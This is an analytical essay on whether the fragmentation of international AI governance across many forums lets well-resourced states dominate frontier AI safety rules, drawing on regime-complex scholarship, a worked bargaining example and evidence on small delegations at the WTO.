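# Do Many Competing AI Forums Let Well-Resourced States Set the Safety Rules?

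## The forums, the safety norms and the question

International AI governance is the set of agreements, standards and institutions through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. It has no central body. UN bodies, the G7 group of industrial democracies, a series of summits, a network of government testing institutes, European lawmakers, technical standards committees and a new organization led by China all work on it, often on the same problems. Having so many forums may give states with more diplomats, more expertise or bigger markets more influence over the safety rules for the most capable systems. It may also make those rules easier or harder for other states to adopt.

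A foreign ministry with only one or two officials for all digital issues would struggle to keep up with the AI forums of July 2026. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN's telecommunications agency (the ITU) ran its AI for Good summit in Geneva the same week. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the ITU launched two new technical groups there, including one on how to verify the identity of AI agents. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The second UN Dialogue follows in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. An official who spent the week of the first Dialogue in Geneva would have trouble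 finding time to read the Shanghai agreement closely, and the technical groups continue their work after the summit. *The Politics of Inevitability* (The Global, 2026) argues that the choice for such states has narrowed to whose approach to align with.

### Many forums, none in charge

Political scientists call this arrangement a *regime complex*, meaning a set of international bodies and agreements that overlap on one subject, with none in charge of the others. Trade is the usual contrast because it has a central institution, the World Trade Organization. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found no such institution for AI. *Fragmentation* is the spread of rule-making on one subject over many separate forums. For example, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the G20 and UNESCO have each adopted AI principles or recommendations.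 Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, see little harm when diplomats working on autonomous weapons and engineers writing risk-management standards for businesses ignore one another, but they do see harm when several bodies write competing versions of the same principles.

States can exploit the number of forums in two ways. *Forum shopping* means choosing the existing forum most likely to produce the result a state wants. A government that wants only voluntary commitments on model testing would rather take its proposal to the G7 than to the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization that writes treaties. *Regime shifting* means moving a subject to a different forum to change the rules over time. Roberts and colleagues note that states that had no part in drafting Council of Europe conventions have refused to ratify them and pushed for a UN process instead. Richer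 states carried out the most famous regime shift, which concerned intellectual property.

Both moves require staff. *Delegation capacity* is the staff, expertise, money and home support a state can put behind its part in a negotiation. Home support might be a lawyer in the capital who can tell the delegate the same day what a clause would mean for the state. A state's population is a poor guide to its delegation capacity. In *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, a master's thesis on small missions to the UN in Geneva, Foloppe (2025) notes that Qatar had eleven diplomats there, while the more populous Central African Republic had four.

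### What frontier safety norms contain

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months. A *frontier safety norm* is a shared expectation, binding or not, about how developers test, report on, secure or limit those models. The EU AI Act's duty on makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents is one. Six demands make up most of the content:

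- Testing before release. The developer checks whether a model can, say, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, and does so before the public gets access.
- Independent evaluation. Someone outside the company, often a government testing institute, repeats or extends those tests. This requires access to the model, which the developer may refuse unless a law compels it.
- Incident reporting. The developer tells an authority, within a set time, when a model has caused serious harm or come close.
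- Published safety frameworks, in which a company writes down in advance what risks it will measure and what it will do about bad results.
- Security, above all against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned). Whoever has a copy can strip out the safeguards.
- Limits tied to capability thresholds. Once a model can do some defined dangerous thing, the developer must add protections or stop.

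Thresholds are probably the hardest of these to agree on. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) thinks the main gap in global AI governance is the absence of red lines, especially for systems that humans could not control or contain. Reviewing a book by Matthijs Maas, he adds that prohibitions of this kind have a better record than bans on particular techniques, but somebody has to specify the harm. In practice, that means writing a test. As Stokel-Walker puts it, "Whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe," and that may be a committee of engineers unknown to any minister.

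### The forums in December 2026

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, sorted fifteen AI forums and instruments by who may join, and the second column below draws on their work. WAICO has changed since they wrote in June. At a November briefing, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said WAICO had 38 founding members and announced China's ratification, according to Mchunu (2026) in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*.

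| Forum | Who may take part | How it decides | Does the output bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Every UN member state; companies and civil society attend | Two co-chairs write a summary | No |
| UNESCO ethics recommendation | Every UNESCO member state | The member states' conference adopts the text | No |
| ITU standards | Every ITU member state; companies can join the technical work | Mostly consensus in study groups | Only if a law or contract requires the standard |
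| ISO and IEC standards | One national standards body per country | Consensus in committee, then a ballot of national bodies | Only if a law or contract requires the standard |
| OECD principles and Global Partnership on AI | Selected members; other states may sign up to the principles | Consensus | No |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The seven members and the EU; others may endorse the results | Consensus | No |
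| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | The host leads the drafting; each government chooses whether to sign | No |
| Network of testing institutes | Institutes of selected governments | Agreement among the institutes | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Council members and certain other states | Negotiated treaty, then ratification state by state | Yes, for states that ratify |
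| EU AI Act | EU member states and the European Parliament | Majority votes | Yes, including for foreign firms selling in the EU |
| African Union strategy, ASEAN guide | States of the region | Mostly consensus | No |
| BRICS statement | BRICS members | Consensus | No |
| WAICO | Any sovereign state | Voting rules still undefined in June 2026 | Founding agreement binds states that ratify; body not yet running in November 2026 |

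The forums that small states can most easily join are those that emphasize safety least. Guey and colleagues scored fifteen cases on an index that adds points for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts points for emphasis on rights and safety. The four forums that screen members by shared values (the G7 process, the Council of Europe convention, the Global Partnership and the testing network) scored between −1 and −1.5. The four open to every state scored between 0 and +2. This pattern deserves some caution because the cases were selected to represent four political blocs, two of the four open forums are Chinese initiatives, and the index combines rights with safety, so it cannot isolate frontier safety.

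In 2024, as Chesterman reports, the UN's advisory body on AI found that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none. But the sample left out the UN's own work, so it measures membership in selective groups. A state that was party to none of the seven may well have adopted the UNESCO recommendation.

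The voluntary texts can still do harm, despite the column of "No" entries. Roberts and colleagues point out that a standard can become compulsory when a legislature writes it into law, or when it becomes the industry's normal practice and companies cannot safely ignore it. A state that skipped the committee may later find that following the text is a condition of doing business.

### Staff, markets and developers

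"Well-resourced" can mean several things here, and they would tilt the rules by different routes.

Delegation capacity matters during the meeting itself, where a state needs people to read the draft, propose other wording and stay until the chair closes the text. Large delegations can cover several meetings at once and send specialists to each, while Foloppe writes that a diplomat from a small delegation often covers several themes without deep expertise in any. The number of forums should affect this resource most directly, since each new body needs more people. How far larger delegations get their way is a separate question, and the World Trade Organization's records offer better evidence on it than anything yet available for AI.

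If companies cannot afford to lose a country's market, its government can legislate at home, without any international forum, and have them follow the same rules elsewhere. Scholars call the European version the "Brussels effect". It looks less benign to the countries on the receiving end. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) count "regulatory spillover" among four asymmetries that they think are dividing developing countries.

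Being home to the leading developers gives a state a different kind of power, because other countries need what those developers have. The developers hold the models that outsiders would have to test and much of the knowledge of which tests are feasible. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) locates advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability mainly in the United States and China, and argues that this limits other countries' ability to shape standards. No matter who drafts it, a rule on testing before release achieves little if those two governments will not apply it.

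A government and its companies are separate actors, however. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still make the decisive choices in setting agendas and negotiating international commitments on AI. Chesterman stresses that a few private firms decide what gets built, how fast and with what safeguards. Both can be right, because Natorski is describing how international texts are negotiated and Chesterman is describing how AI models are developed. A home state's leverage then depends on how willing it is to use its power over its own firms.

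The United States and China have all three resources. The EU has the market and the staff but few of the leading developers. Singapore has a small market but negotiates effectively. It led a coalition of more than sixty small states in the talks on the UN's 2024 Pact for the Future, according to *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024). The paper describes how small states gain influence by becoming experts on a narrow subject, chairing negotiations, mediating and forming coalitions. Singapore was a partner in that project, and much of the evidence comes from the UN, where every state has a seat, whereas a state can hardly chair negotiations in a forum that has not invited it.

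### Drafting, adoption, practice

A state can help write a norm, accept one, or have the means to apply one. One of these is present without the others more often than talk of "influence" suggests.

UNESCO's recommendation shows that states can accept norms without applying them. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on its policy tools when Roberts and colleagues reviewed the record in 2024. The rest faced no consequences because the recommendation is not binding. Wide adoption can also result from vague drafting. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, but Roberts and colleagues observe that the EU interpreted this principle as requiring a ban on facial recognition, while China permitted systems that recognize ethnicity.

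Even a precise rule can fail if the regulator lacks staff. In the opinion piece *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein draws on experience in the Cayman Islands' digital strategy to argue that many countries look first to the EU AI Act, which EU lawmakers designed for states with dedicated regulators. A parliament can copy a statute quickly, but a regulator with three specialists cannot examine a frontier model and will end up relying on the developer's word or on another government's tests.

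Small states can draft a document that has little effect. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first UN Dialogue, so their ambassadors wrote its 18-page summary, which commits nobody to anything. The UN's count of a hundred absent states covers only adoption of the seven texts. It cannot show who wrote them, because a government may sign a declaration without having helped to write it.

### Compared with what?

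Finding that a few large states draft most frontier safety norms and the rest sign what they receive would not be enough to show that the number of forums is to blame. For each case, we also have to ask whether a single forum would have produced a more equal result.

The answer depends on which single forum the many are compared with. A body of all 193 UN members working by consensus would give a small foreign ministry one agenda to follow and, on paper, a veto, but Washington and Beijing would have the same veto. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusiveness that makes a universal process legitimate also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, they had no appetite for an ambitious new institution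 and little money for one. The realistic alternative to many forums may therefore be a weaker rule, or none. Formal equality would also leave informal inequalities in place. Foloppe lists untranslated drafts and closed-door meetings among the things that already hold small delegations back inside the UN.

A single forum could also have few members. Roberts and colleagues suggest that, legitimacy aside, an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to contain the main risks, because so few governments have the capacity to develop and regulate advanced AI. Such an agreement would end much of the fragmentation, but almost every state would have no part in drafting the rules.

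The kind of resource also matters. If small states lose because they cannot staff a dozen processes, merging the processes should help them, at least somewhat. A merger would change much less if they lose because the EU can legislate for its own market, or because the models sit in American and Chinese data centres. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing how the same states negotiate the same subject in different kinds of forum, or by following a subject as it moves from one forum to another. AI allows only rough versions of that comparison, since it has never had a single forum. Trade and intellectual property have a longer record, which includes rules that governments moved between forums.

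## Why many forums might favour strong states, and why they might not

Lawyers and political scientists were arguing about how having many forums affects weak states long before governments negotiated over AI. Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, made the most serious accusation, that powerful states work to keep international law fragmented because fragmentation preserves their dominance at a time when open hierarchy looks illegitimate. Many legal scholars then saw the spread of international institutions as harmless, or even as healthy competition. Benvenisti and Downs accepted that governments set up many specialized institutions simply because specialized problems came up at different times, so strategy explains only part of the fragmentation.

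### Fragmentation as a strategy

The core of the argument is vote trading, or *logrolling*. Weak states outnumber powerful ones, but they differ more from one another in their economies, institutions and geography, so they rarely want the same thing on any one issue. National legislators with this problem trade votes across issues. Suppose one government mainly wants access to computing power, another wants help against faked election videos, and a third wants foreign developers to report accidents quickly. In a body that handles all three subjects, each can support the other two in return for their support. If each subject has its own body, the other two governments gain nothing there by supporting the one that cares about it.

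Benvenisti and Downs think powerful states, particularly the United States, have relied on four strategies that make such coalitions more expensive to organize:

- Many narrow agreements in place of a few broad ones. A narrow agreement leaves little to trade, and every additional one needs its own delegates and lawyers.
- One-off or infrequent negotiations. Vote trading depends on an expectation that a favour this year will earn a favour next year. If the conference may never meet again, nobody can count on repayment, and weak states have to rebuild their coalition each time.
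- Tightly limited treaty bodies. An independent secretariat can do research and drafting that a small ministry cannot afford, and a court can hold a strong state to a text after the negotiators have gone home. Powerful states avoid creating such bodies, or restrict their authority when they cannot avoid it.
- Threats to leave, or to switch forums, when the weak begin to win. The threat can work without anyone carrying it out, because the other members know how little the agreement would be worth without its largest party. Weak states can threaten to leave too, but few negotiators would rewrite a text to keep them.

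Narrow agreements and one-off meetings hurt states that lack staff. A threat to leave a forum, however, gives a state influence only if the other members need its market or technology.

The evidence that governments do this on purpose is weaker than the theory. Benvenisti and Downs cite Paul Kennedy's history of the UN, according to which the great powers did nothing to bring agencies such as the International Monetary Fund under the UN's Economic and Social Council, although the UN Charter called for it. This could have been a strategy, but governments that saw no benefit in coordination would have done the same. Benvenisti and Downs also treat the lack of redistribution between rich and poor countries as a sign that the strategies work, but this is a weak inference because many other things could explain it. They accept that weak states, together with international judges and officials,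 sometimes resist successfully, for instance by linking separate agreements so that coalitions can form across them.

### Overlapping rules and the cost of breaking them

The political scientist Daniel Drezner reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2008), a commentary on a group of studies that Alter and Meunier (2009) published in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*. He first asked why institutions constrain powerful states at all. The usual answer is that a clear rule serves as a *focal point*, a solution that everyone expects everyone else to adopt. When a state breaks the rule, others notice, and its reputation suffers. If the rule is law, the state has also broken a legal obligation.

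Additional rules make it harder to hold a government to any one of them. If one agreement requires developers to report a serious AI incident within 15 days and another asks only for a report "in a reasonable time", a government whose leading developer takes 40 days can say that it follows the second. Other governments then have to argue about which text applies before they can accuse anyone of breaking it, so defection is less risky. A weak state could in principle use the same excuse, but Drezner argues that when two rules conflict, the state with more power to enforce its own reading has the advantage.

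Overlap also favours states with more expertise, because someone has to know what all the agreements require and where they contradict one another. Drezner considers this a trivial expense for a large bureaucracy, but specialists are scarce in much of the developing world. Some governments hire Western law firms to fill the gap, but he notes that they then face a shortage of money instead. Delegation capacity therefore still matters after negotiations end, when governments argue about what they signed.

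Drezner also doubts that weak states keep what they win. He cites the World Trade Organization's 2001 declaration on access to medicines, which developing countries secured. He argues that American pressure through bilateral deals then undermined it.

Christina Davis, a contributor to the same group of studies, expected reputation to work in the opposite direction. A state that breaks one trade agreement may lose the trust of its partners in several others, so a denser set of agreements could discourage states from breaking them. Drezner answers that recent research had found that reputation matters less than scholars once believed. Neither argument settles the question for AI, where most of the texts are voluntary. Drezner also qualifies his conclusion: he suggests that the effect of overlap may depend on how easily a powerful state or interest group can capture the individual bodies.

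### What weak states can do with a second forum

Alter and Meunier asked their contributors, who covered subjects from refugees to military alliances, to imagine what would have happened without the overlapping institutions. The contributors concluded that the overlap sometimes helped powerful states and sometimes helped weaker states and campaign groups. In intellectual property, the case best known from Laurence Helfer's work, developing countries that had lost at the World Trade Organization took their arguments to health and other bodies and brought the results back there.

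*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) describes how this can work. For most of history, seeds and other plant material were free for anyone to take. When biotechnology made them more valuable, companies wanted patents on improved varieties, and developing countries wanted a share of the profits from plants that grew on their land. The United States pursued patents in the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization, where it could offer access to its market in return. Developing countries preferred the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which was open to all states and which they dominated. They also used the talks that led to the 1992 biodiversity convention. Those talks had begun as a conservation project, but developing countries fairly easily added their demands on patents and profit-sharing. The convention's rules partly undercut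 those of the trade agreement.

The trade organization and the biodiversity convention had broadly the same members, but trade and finance ministers represented them in the first and environment ministers in the second. A weak state may therefore gain from a second forum even if the same governments attend, because the officials it negotiates with have different priorities. Benvenisti and Downs omit this possibility from their account, in which powerful states mostly act as single players.

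Raustiala and Victor call one of the tactics *strategic inconsistency*. A group of states deliberately writes a rule that conflicts with a rule elsewhere, so that negotiators have to deal with the conflict. This can let the group set an agenda that it could not have set by asking. A 2002 treaty resolved some of the accumulated conflicts over plants by creating a shared pool of 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Companies that sell products based on the pool pay part of their profits into a fund. Weak states were only partly responsible for the treaty, which also drew on a decade of practical trouble at international seed banks. Campaigns to protect the traditional knowledge of indigenous peoples had changed little in practice, which Raustiala and Victor attribute mainly to opposition from key states.

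A second forum can also help a weak government at the expense of the norm. Kelley (2008), in *The More The Merrier?*, studied election monitoring, where governments can choose among many organizations. She thinks fewer countries might accept monitors if the UN were the only provider, because some would expect it to be biased against them. Choice therefore helps adoption, but it also lets governments invite friendly monitors. In her data on 577 missions between 1980 and 2004, 22 missions endorsed elections that at least one other organization had denounced, and another 34 gave an ambiguous verdict on such elections. The same could happen with competing tests of AI models.

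### When one forum is worse

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) defend fragmentation, arguing that the alternative is often an agreement with little substance. They expect a single comprehensive institution only where nearly all the most powerful actors want similar things. Otherwise, a universal forum may produce something like the Kyoto Protocol. Nearly every state belonged to the UN climate convention behind it, but the protocol placed no obligations on developing countries and the United States never ratified it. Keohane and Victor judge its practical effect "narrow, thin and ultimately symbolic". Some studies found that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty about the ozone layer, had done much more than Kyoto to reduce warming gases.

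This is mostly an argument about effectiveness. Keohane and Victor observe that governments often form clubs to limit the benefits to members, so a more effective set of climate agreements could still leave weak states outside. They also say that a regime complex has to be coherent and accountable, among other criteria, and they thought the climate arrangements of the time did not meet them. In a lecture of the same title at the London School of Economics, Keohane (2010) said that an optimal comprehensive regime would be better, but that regime complexes were the best available under the political circumstances.

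A single forum can also be slow. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. AI would change during talks that long, and the leading developers could be left to establish the practice by themselves. A central institution is also at risk of capture, because lobbyists have only one target. The paper cites undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But it adds that many institutions may be easier for powerful actors to capture, because only those actors can afford to send people to every meeting.

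### A reporting deadline in numbers

Keohane and Victor argue that a state's bargaining power depends partly on how well off it would be if the talks failed. A small invented example shows how much this can matter.

Suppose a strong state, home to several leading AI developers, and a coalition of weak states are negotiating how many days a developer has to report a serious incident to foreign governments. The strong state wants 30 days and the coalition wants the report at once. An agreement on *x* days is worth *x* points to the strong state and 30 − *x* points to the coalition. If there is no other forum, both get nothing when the talks fail. If they divide the gains from agreeing equally, they settle on 15 days.

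Now the strong state can also turn to a club with a few allies, where it could adopt a lenient rule worth 12 points to it. The coalition has no such alternative. An agreement in the main forum is still worth 30 points in total, but the strong state will not accept fewer than the 12 it could get elsewhere, so only 18 points remain to be divided. It gets 12 plus half of the remaining 18, or 21 points, and the deadline becomes 21 days. Having the alternative moves the deadline by six days, even though the strong state stays in the main forum.

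A second forum then opens to the coalition. Perhaps some middle-sized markets are willing to require prompt reports from anyone who sells there, which is also worth 12 points to the coalition. Only 6 points now depend on agreement in the main forum, so each side gets 12 + 3 = 15, and the deadline returns to 15 days. In general, if the alternatives are worth *S* to the strong state and *W* to the coalition, the deadline is (30 + *S* − *W*) / 2.

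| Situation | Strong state's alternative (*S*) | Coalition's alternative (*W*) | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forum only | 0 | 0 | 15 days |
| A club for the strong state | 12 | 0 | 21 days |
| A second forum for the coalition too | 12 | 12 | 15 days |
| The same, but staffing the second forum costs the coalition 4 points | 12 | 8 | 17 days |
| Both sides have better alternatives | 18 | 14 | No common rule |

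The number of forums matters less than what each side could get in them. The fourth row shows the effect of delegation capacity, since a state gains less leverage from threatening to use a forum it cannot staff. In the last row, the alternatives add up to more than the 30 points available from an agreement, so each side does better in its own forum and there is no longer a common rule.

The equal split is a strong assumption. In some other bargaining models, an alternative matters only if it is better than the deal a party would get anyway, so a club worth 12 points would not affect a compromise worth 15. The example also leaves out enforcement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats cooperation as two linked problems, first bargaining over which agreement to adopt and then enforcing it. A strong state could accept 15 days and later decline to penalize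 a developer that took 40.

### The dispute reaches AI

Cihon and colleagues wrote when AI had far fewer forums, and they did not firmly favour either a central institution or many separate ones. They cited lower participation costs and greater political power as arguments for a central institution, and slowness and the difficulty of getting many states to accept strict rules as arguments against it. They noted that the United States had done most of the successful forum shopping, and that leading AI companies had joined the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give UN efforts the same priority. They worried more about a badly designed central body than about fragmentation, and recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradicted one another, coordinated, and filled gaps. Applying that test now means deciding whether the UN Dialogue and WAICO are filling gaps or splitting governments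 into camps.

Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the search for a single institution had faded less than a year after OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It gives three reasons for preferring a regime complex. Different problems, such as military use and access to the technology, need work at the same time. Policymakers can choose different participants for different issues. Governments can also make progress through voluntary agreements while treaties remain out of reach. The paper also warns of gaps, duplication and forum shopping, especially between the United States and China.

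Benvenisti and Downs worry about the freedom to vary who takes part. A government that already has a seat will usually choose the participants. Carnegie's remedy is shared principles and wider participation on some issues, but defenders of this remedy would have to explain why governments that benefit from selective membership would agree to widen it.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that consolidation is premature. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. In their view, duplicate efforts provide resilience and serve as natural experiments, some of which will fail. They want low- and middle-income countries to have better access to standards bodies, and expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies.

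Comparing AI forums to the internet can support either side of the argument. Kerry and colleagues' own maps show a few large hubs and very little infrastructure in Africa, relative to its area and population. If forums resemble that network, adding more of them mainly helps governments that are already well connected. A defender of the network model would have to show that poorly connected states use the alternative forums, and that someone shuts down failed experiments.

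Marwala (2026), in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, worries more about companies than about states. *Regulatory arbitrage* means exploiting differences between jurisdictions to avoid a burdensome rule. For example, a developer may move its work from a country that requires demanding safety tests to one that does not. Large firms can also afford the lawyers that dozens of different regimes require, while small ones often cannot. Marwala fears that some countries and companies will control the technology while others follow their rules. He does not expect a single global regulator, and proposes that governments recognize one another's safety certificates based on common technical standards. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* starts from much the same facts but is more optimistic, concluding that companies that learn to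 navigate the differences will shape AI's future.

Marwala describes the mechanism but names no developer that has moved to escape a safety rule. An example would strengthen the argument, because frontier developers also need chips, electricity, engineers and customers, which they cannot easily take with them. Under mutual recognition, a state that accepts another's certificate also accepts the tests behind it. If well-resourced states write the common standard, small states would save money on regulation but have no part in drafting it.

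### What each side predicts

The two accounts lead to different expectations about AI:

| What to look at | If many forums favour strong states | If many forums help weak states |
|---|---|---|
| After a strong state loses an argument | It takes the subject to a club, and the club's text becomes the working rule | Weak states also move the subject, and their text forces a renegotiation |
| Origin of the wording | New texts repeat drafts from strong states or their clubs | Phrases from open forums or small-state coalitions appear in texts that strong states accept |
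| Use of staff | Small states attend fewer meetings, or attend without submitting proposals | Small states concentrate on a few forums and change the text there |
| Bargains across issues | Safety, computing access and trade stay in separate agreements | Weak states trade support on one subject for gains on another |
| Conflicts between rules | Strong states cite the looser rule when they depart from the stricter one | Conflicts lead negotiators to revise the stricter or the looser text |
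| Several years later | Concessions to weak states have shrunk in practice | National laws and company practice still reflect them |

Keohane and Victor's argument also implies a separate prediction about adoption, that a universal forum will produce vague rules or lose its most important members whenever the leading AI powers disagree. This could be true even if every entry in the left-hand column is too. If strong states wrote the only effective rules, that would be consistent with both Benvenisti and Downs's argument and the case for clubs, though it would disappoint defenders of clubs.

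Examples of the Brussels effect would tell us little about whether having many forums favours strong states, because the effect does not depend on how many international forums exist. Alter and Meunier would not expect overlapping forums to make a meaningful difference when governments already agree about a rule, so the useful cases are those in which states wanted different things.

The last row is hard to assess this early. Developing countries celebrated the medicines declaration in 2001, and Drezner's verdict on it relied partly on an Oxfam report from 2006. Most of the AI forums are less than five years old.

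## Small missions at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) comes closer than any AI body to being a single forum for its subject. Its 166 members share one secretariat and one set of core agreements, and they do most of their negotiating in Geneva. Small states have still struggled to keep up since it opened in 1995, which suggests that the number of forums is not their only problem and that a shortage of staff can hurt a state even in one forum. The WTO's record, together with evidence from UN and climate talks, also helps separate the effect of delegation size from that of wealth, since rich countries may both win more and send bigger delegations.

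### Forty meetings a week

WTO members make nearly all their decisions by consensus. A proposal passes unless a member at the meeting formally objects, so St Lucia has the same veto as the United States, but only if it has a delegate there.

Most of the bargaining happens before that meeting. A government submits a proposal to one of the WTO's thirty or so committees, councils and working groups. The chair asks delegations privately what they could accept, brings together the ones that care most, and writes a draft. If major disagreements remain, the director-general or a chair may invite a few dozen delegations to a closed meeting called a Green Room. Everyone else sees the result after the most active governments have accepted it. They can still object, but that would hold up a finished deal, perhaps one backed by a country that gives them aid.

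Small missions can follow only part of the WTO's work. Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd reported in *Developing Country Coalitions in the WTO* (2011) that most poor and weak countries had two or three professional staff in Geneva. In older figures that openDemocracy published, the economist Håkan Nordström counted 40 to 45 meetings in a typical week and thought that a country needed at least three full-time staff to cover the essential ones. Rich countries had seven staff on average, and the poorest had one. Thirty countries had no permanent mission.

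By the early 2020s, small island states averaged about three professionals at their WTO missions, the least developed countries between four and five, and OECD members nearly eight. These averages probably understate the difference. Most missions from the least developed countries also cover the UN bodies in Geneva, on subjects from health to labour rights, while the EU's member states leave most trade negotiating to the European Commission.

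Small states are short of trade staff in their capitals as well as in Geneva. In *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, Jones and Deere Birkbeck (2011) gathered the views of more than eighty trade negotiators from thirty small states through an online survey, interviews and country case studies. On average, the states had four officials in the capital working full-time on trade negotiations. Twenty small states that were WTO members or observers had no permanent office in Geneva.

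Many of the negotiators did not know what their governments wanted. Of the 31 whom Jones and Deere Birkbeck interviewed, 22 lacked clearly defined priorities. More than half of the survey's respondents received feedback from home only sometimes, rarely or almost never, and one diplomat in Geneva admitted to speaking from personal experience because there was no government position. In trade talks with the EU, nine of 18 representatives in Brussels relied on the EU itself as a main source of information. Sending another diplomat to Geneva would do little to solve these problems. Mauritius, the study's best counterexample, kept a stable team of ten experienced negotiators from the public and private sectors through changes of government.

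Jones and Deere Birkbeck conclude that small states can have a decisive influence if they organize well. But their evidence is mostly negotiators' own perceptions, and some diplomats were more skeptical. One told Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd that certain countries may look strong "only because those around them are so weak".

### Does a bigger delegation win more?

*Participation of Developing Countries in the WTO* (2010) used the organization's official records for 2003 and found that members' activity closely tracked their size and income. Small and poor members took especially little part in the committees and working groups, where most of the substantive work happens. Participation is also uneven in other forums where states have equal speaking rights. Across 520 international negotiations, including many at the UN, powerful states with broad interests were among the most active. The least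 active were smaller states that had neither a regional group to support them nor a government able to prepare positions in time.

Small countries sometimes send no one to international negotiations. *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations* (Klöck and Castro, 2022) followed 112 countries with populations of 11 million or less through 54 UN climate meetings between 1995 and 2019. On average, 13 missed each annual summit and 27 missed each technical meeting in between.

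Speaking often in negotiations is a poor sign of success. In an analysis of EU lawmaking published by LSE (2013), the member states that intervened most tended to do worst in the bargaining, perhaps because governments speak up when a negotiation is going against them. *Developing States and the WTO* objects more generally to measuring influence by counting staff and submissions, and cites WTO negotiations in which developing countries had significant influence despite low counts.

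Governments also choose how many people to send. Vlcek (2023) examined delegations to the UN General Assembly from 1993 to 2016 and found that both national capacity and interest in particular issues made them larger. Norway, Nigeria and Bangladesh sent large delegations. A government that cares a great deal about a subject will probably send more people and offer more concessions to get its way, so researchers cannot assume the extra people caused the result.

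The most direct test comes from the climate talks. Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, used interviews with delegates from 58 countries to establish what each country wanted on eight issues, such as emission targets and finance. He then compared the answers with what governments agreed at Cancún in December 2010. A country's score on an issue was:

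success = 100 × (1 − distance between its position and the outcome ÷ greatest possible distance)

Suppose positions run from 0 to 10 and governments settle on 4. No country can be more than 6 away from that outcome. A country that wanted 7 is 3 away, half the maximum distance, so it scores 50.

With other factors held constant, the country with the largest economy would score over 30 points more than the one with the smallest. Delegation size made no detectable difference. It seemed to matter when Weiler left the size of the economy out of the calculation, as one would expect if larger delegations only reflected larger economies.

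This result counts against the view that small states lose because they cannot staff the talks, but does not refute it. Weiler counted everyone on the official participant list, and not all of them negotiate. His data came from delegates at the talks, so a country that stayed away could not be in the sample. The result is therefore better evidence about going from 10 delegates to 50 than about going from none to two. The measure of success is also a little odd, because a country with moderate demands scores well even if it influenced nobody, while the United States, with some of the most extreme positions, came near the bottom.

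The political scientist Sabrina Arias found another way to separate the effect of diplomats' experience from that of national wealth. She compiled 21,159 entries on UN ambassadors and their deputies from 1946 to 2018, according to Lehigh University's *The Power of Persistence*, then looked at what happened when an experienced ambassador died unexpectedly in office. Such a death puts a novice in charge of the mission without changing the country's economy. Afterwards, the country took less part in setting the General Assembly's agenda. Arias also compared ambassadors' tenure with proposed agenda items at the WTO and its predecessor, and found that experience played a similar role there.

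Her evidence is about which subjects governments discuss, while Weiler's is about what they finally agree on. Both could be right if skilled diplomats can get a small country's problem onto the agenda but economic weight counts for more in the final bargain. This is an interpretation of indirect evidence, because none of these studies measures how much members gained from a WTO negotiation while separating the effect of mission size from that of market size.

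### Lawyers and retaliation

WTO disputes allow a cleaner comparison between staff and market power. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a case before a panel. If the loser does not comply, the winner may get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. The complainant needs legal expertise to win the case and a market the other side values to make the threat of tariffs hurt.

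Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2009), in *Does legal capacity matter?*, surveyed all WTO members about their staff, organization and experience, and interviewed more than three dozen representatives in Geneva. They built an index of legal capacity from the answers. None of the usual proxies for legal capacity, including income per head and the number of delegates in Geneva, correlated strongly with the index. This weakens any study that measures capacity by counting delegates, including those that find no effect.

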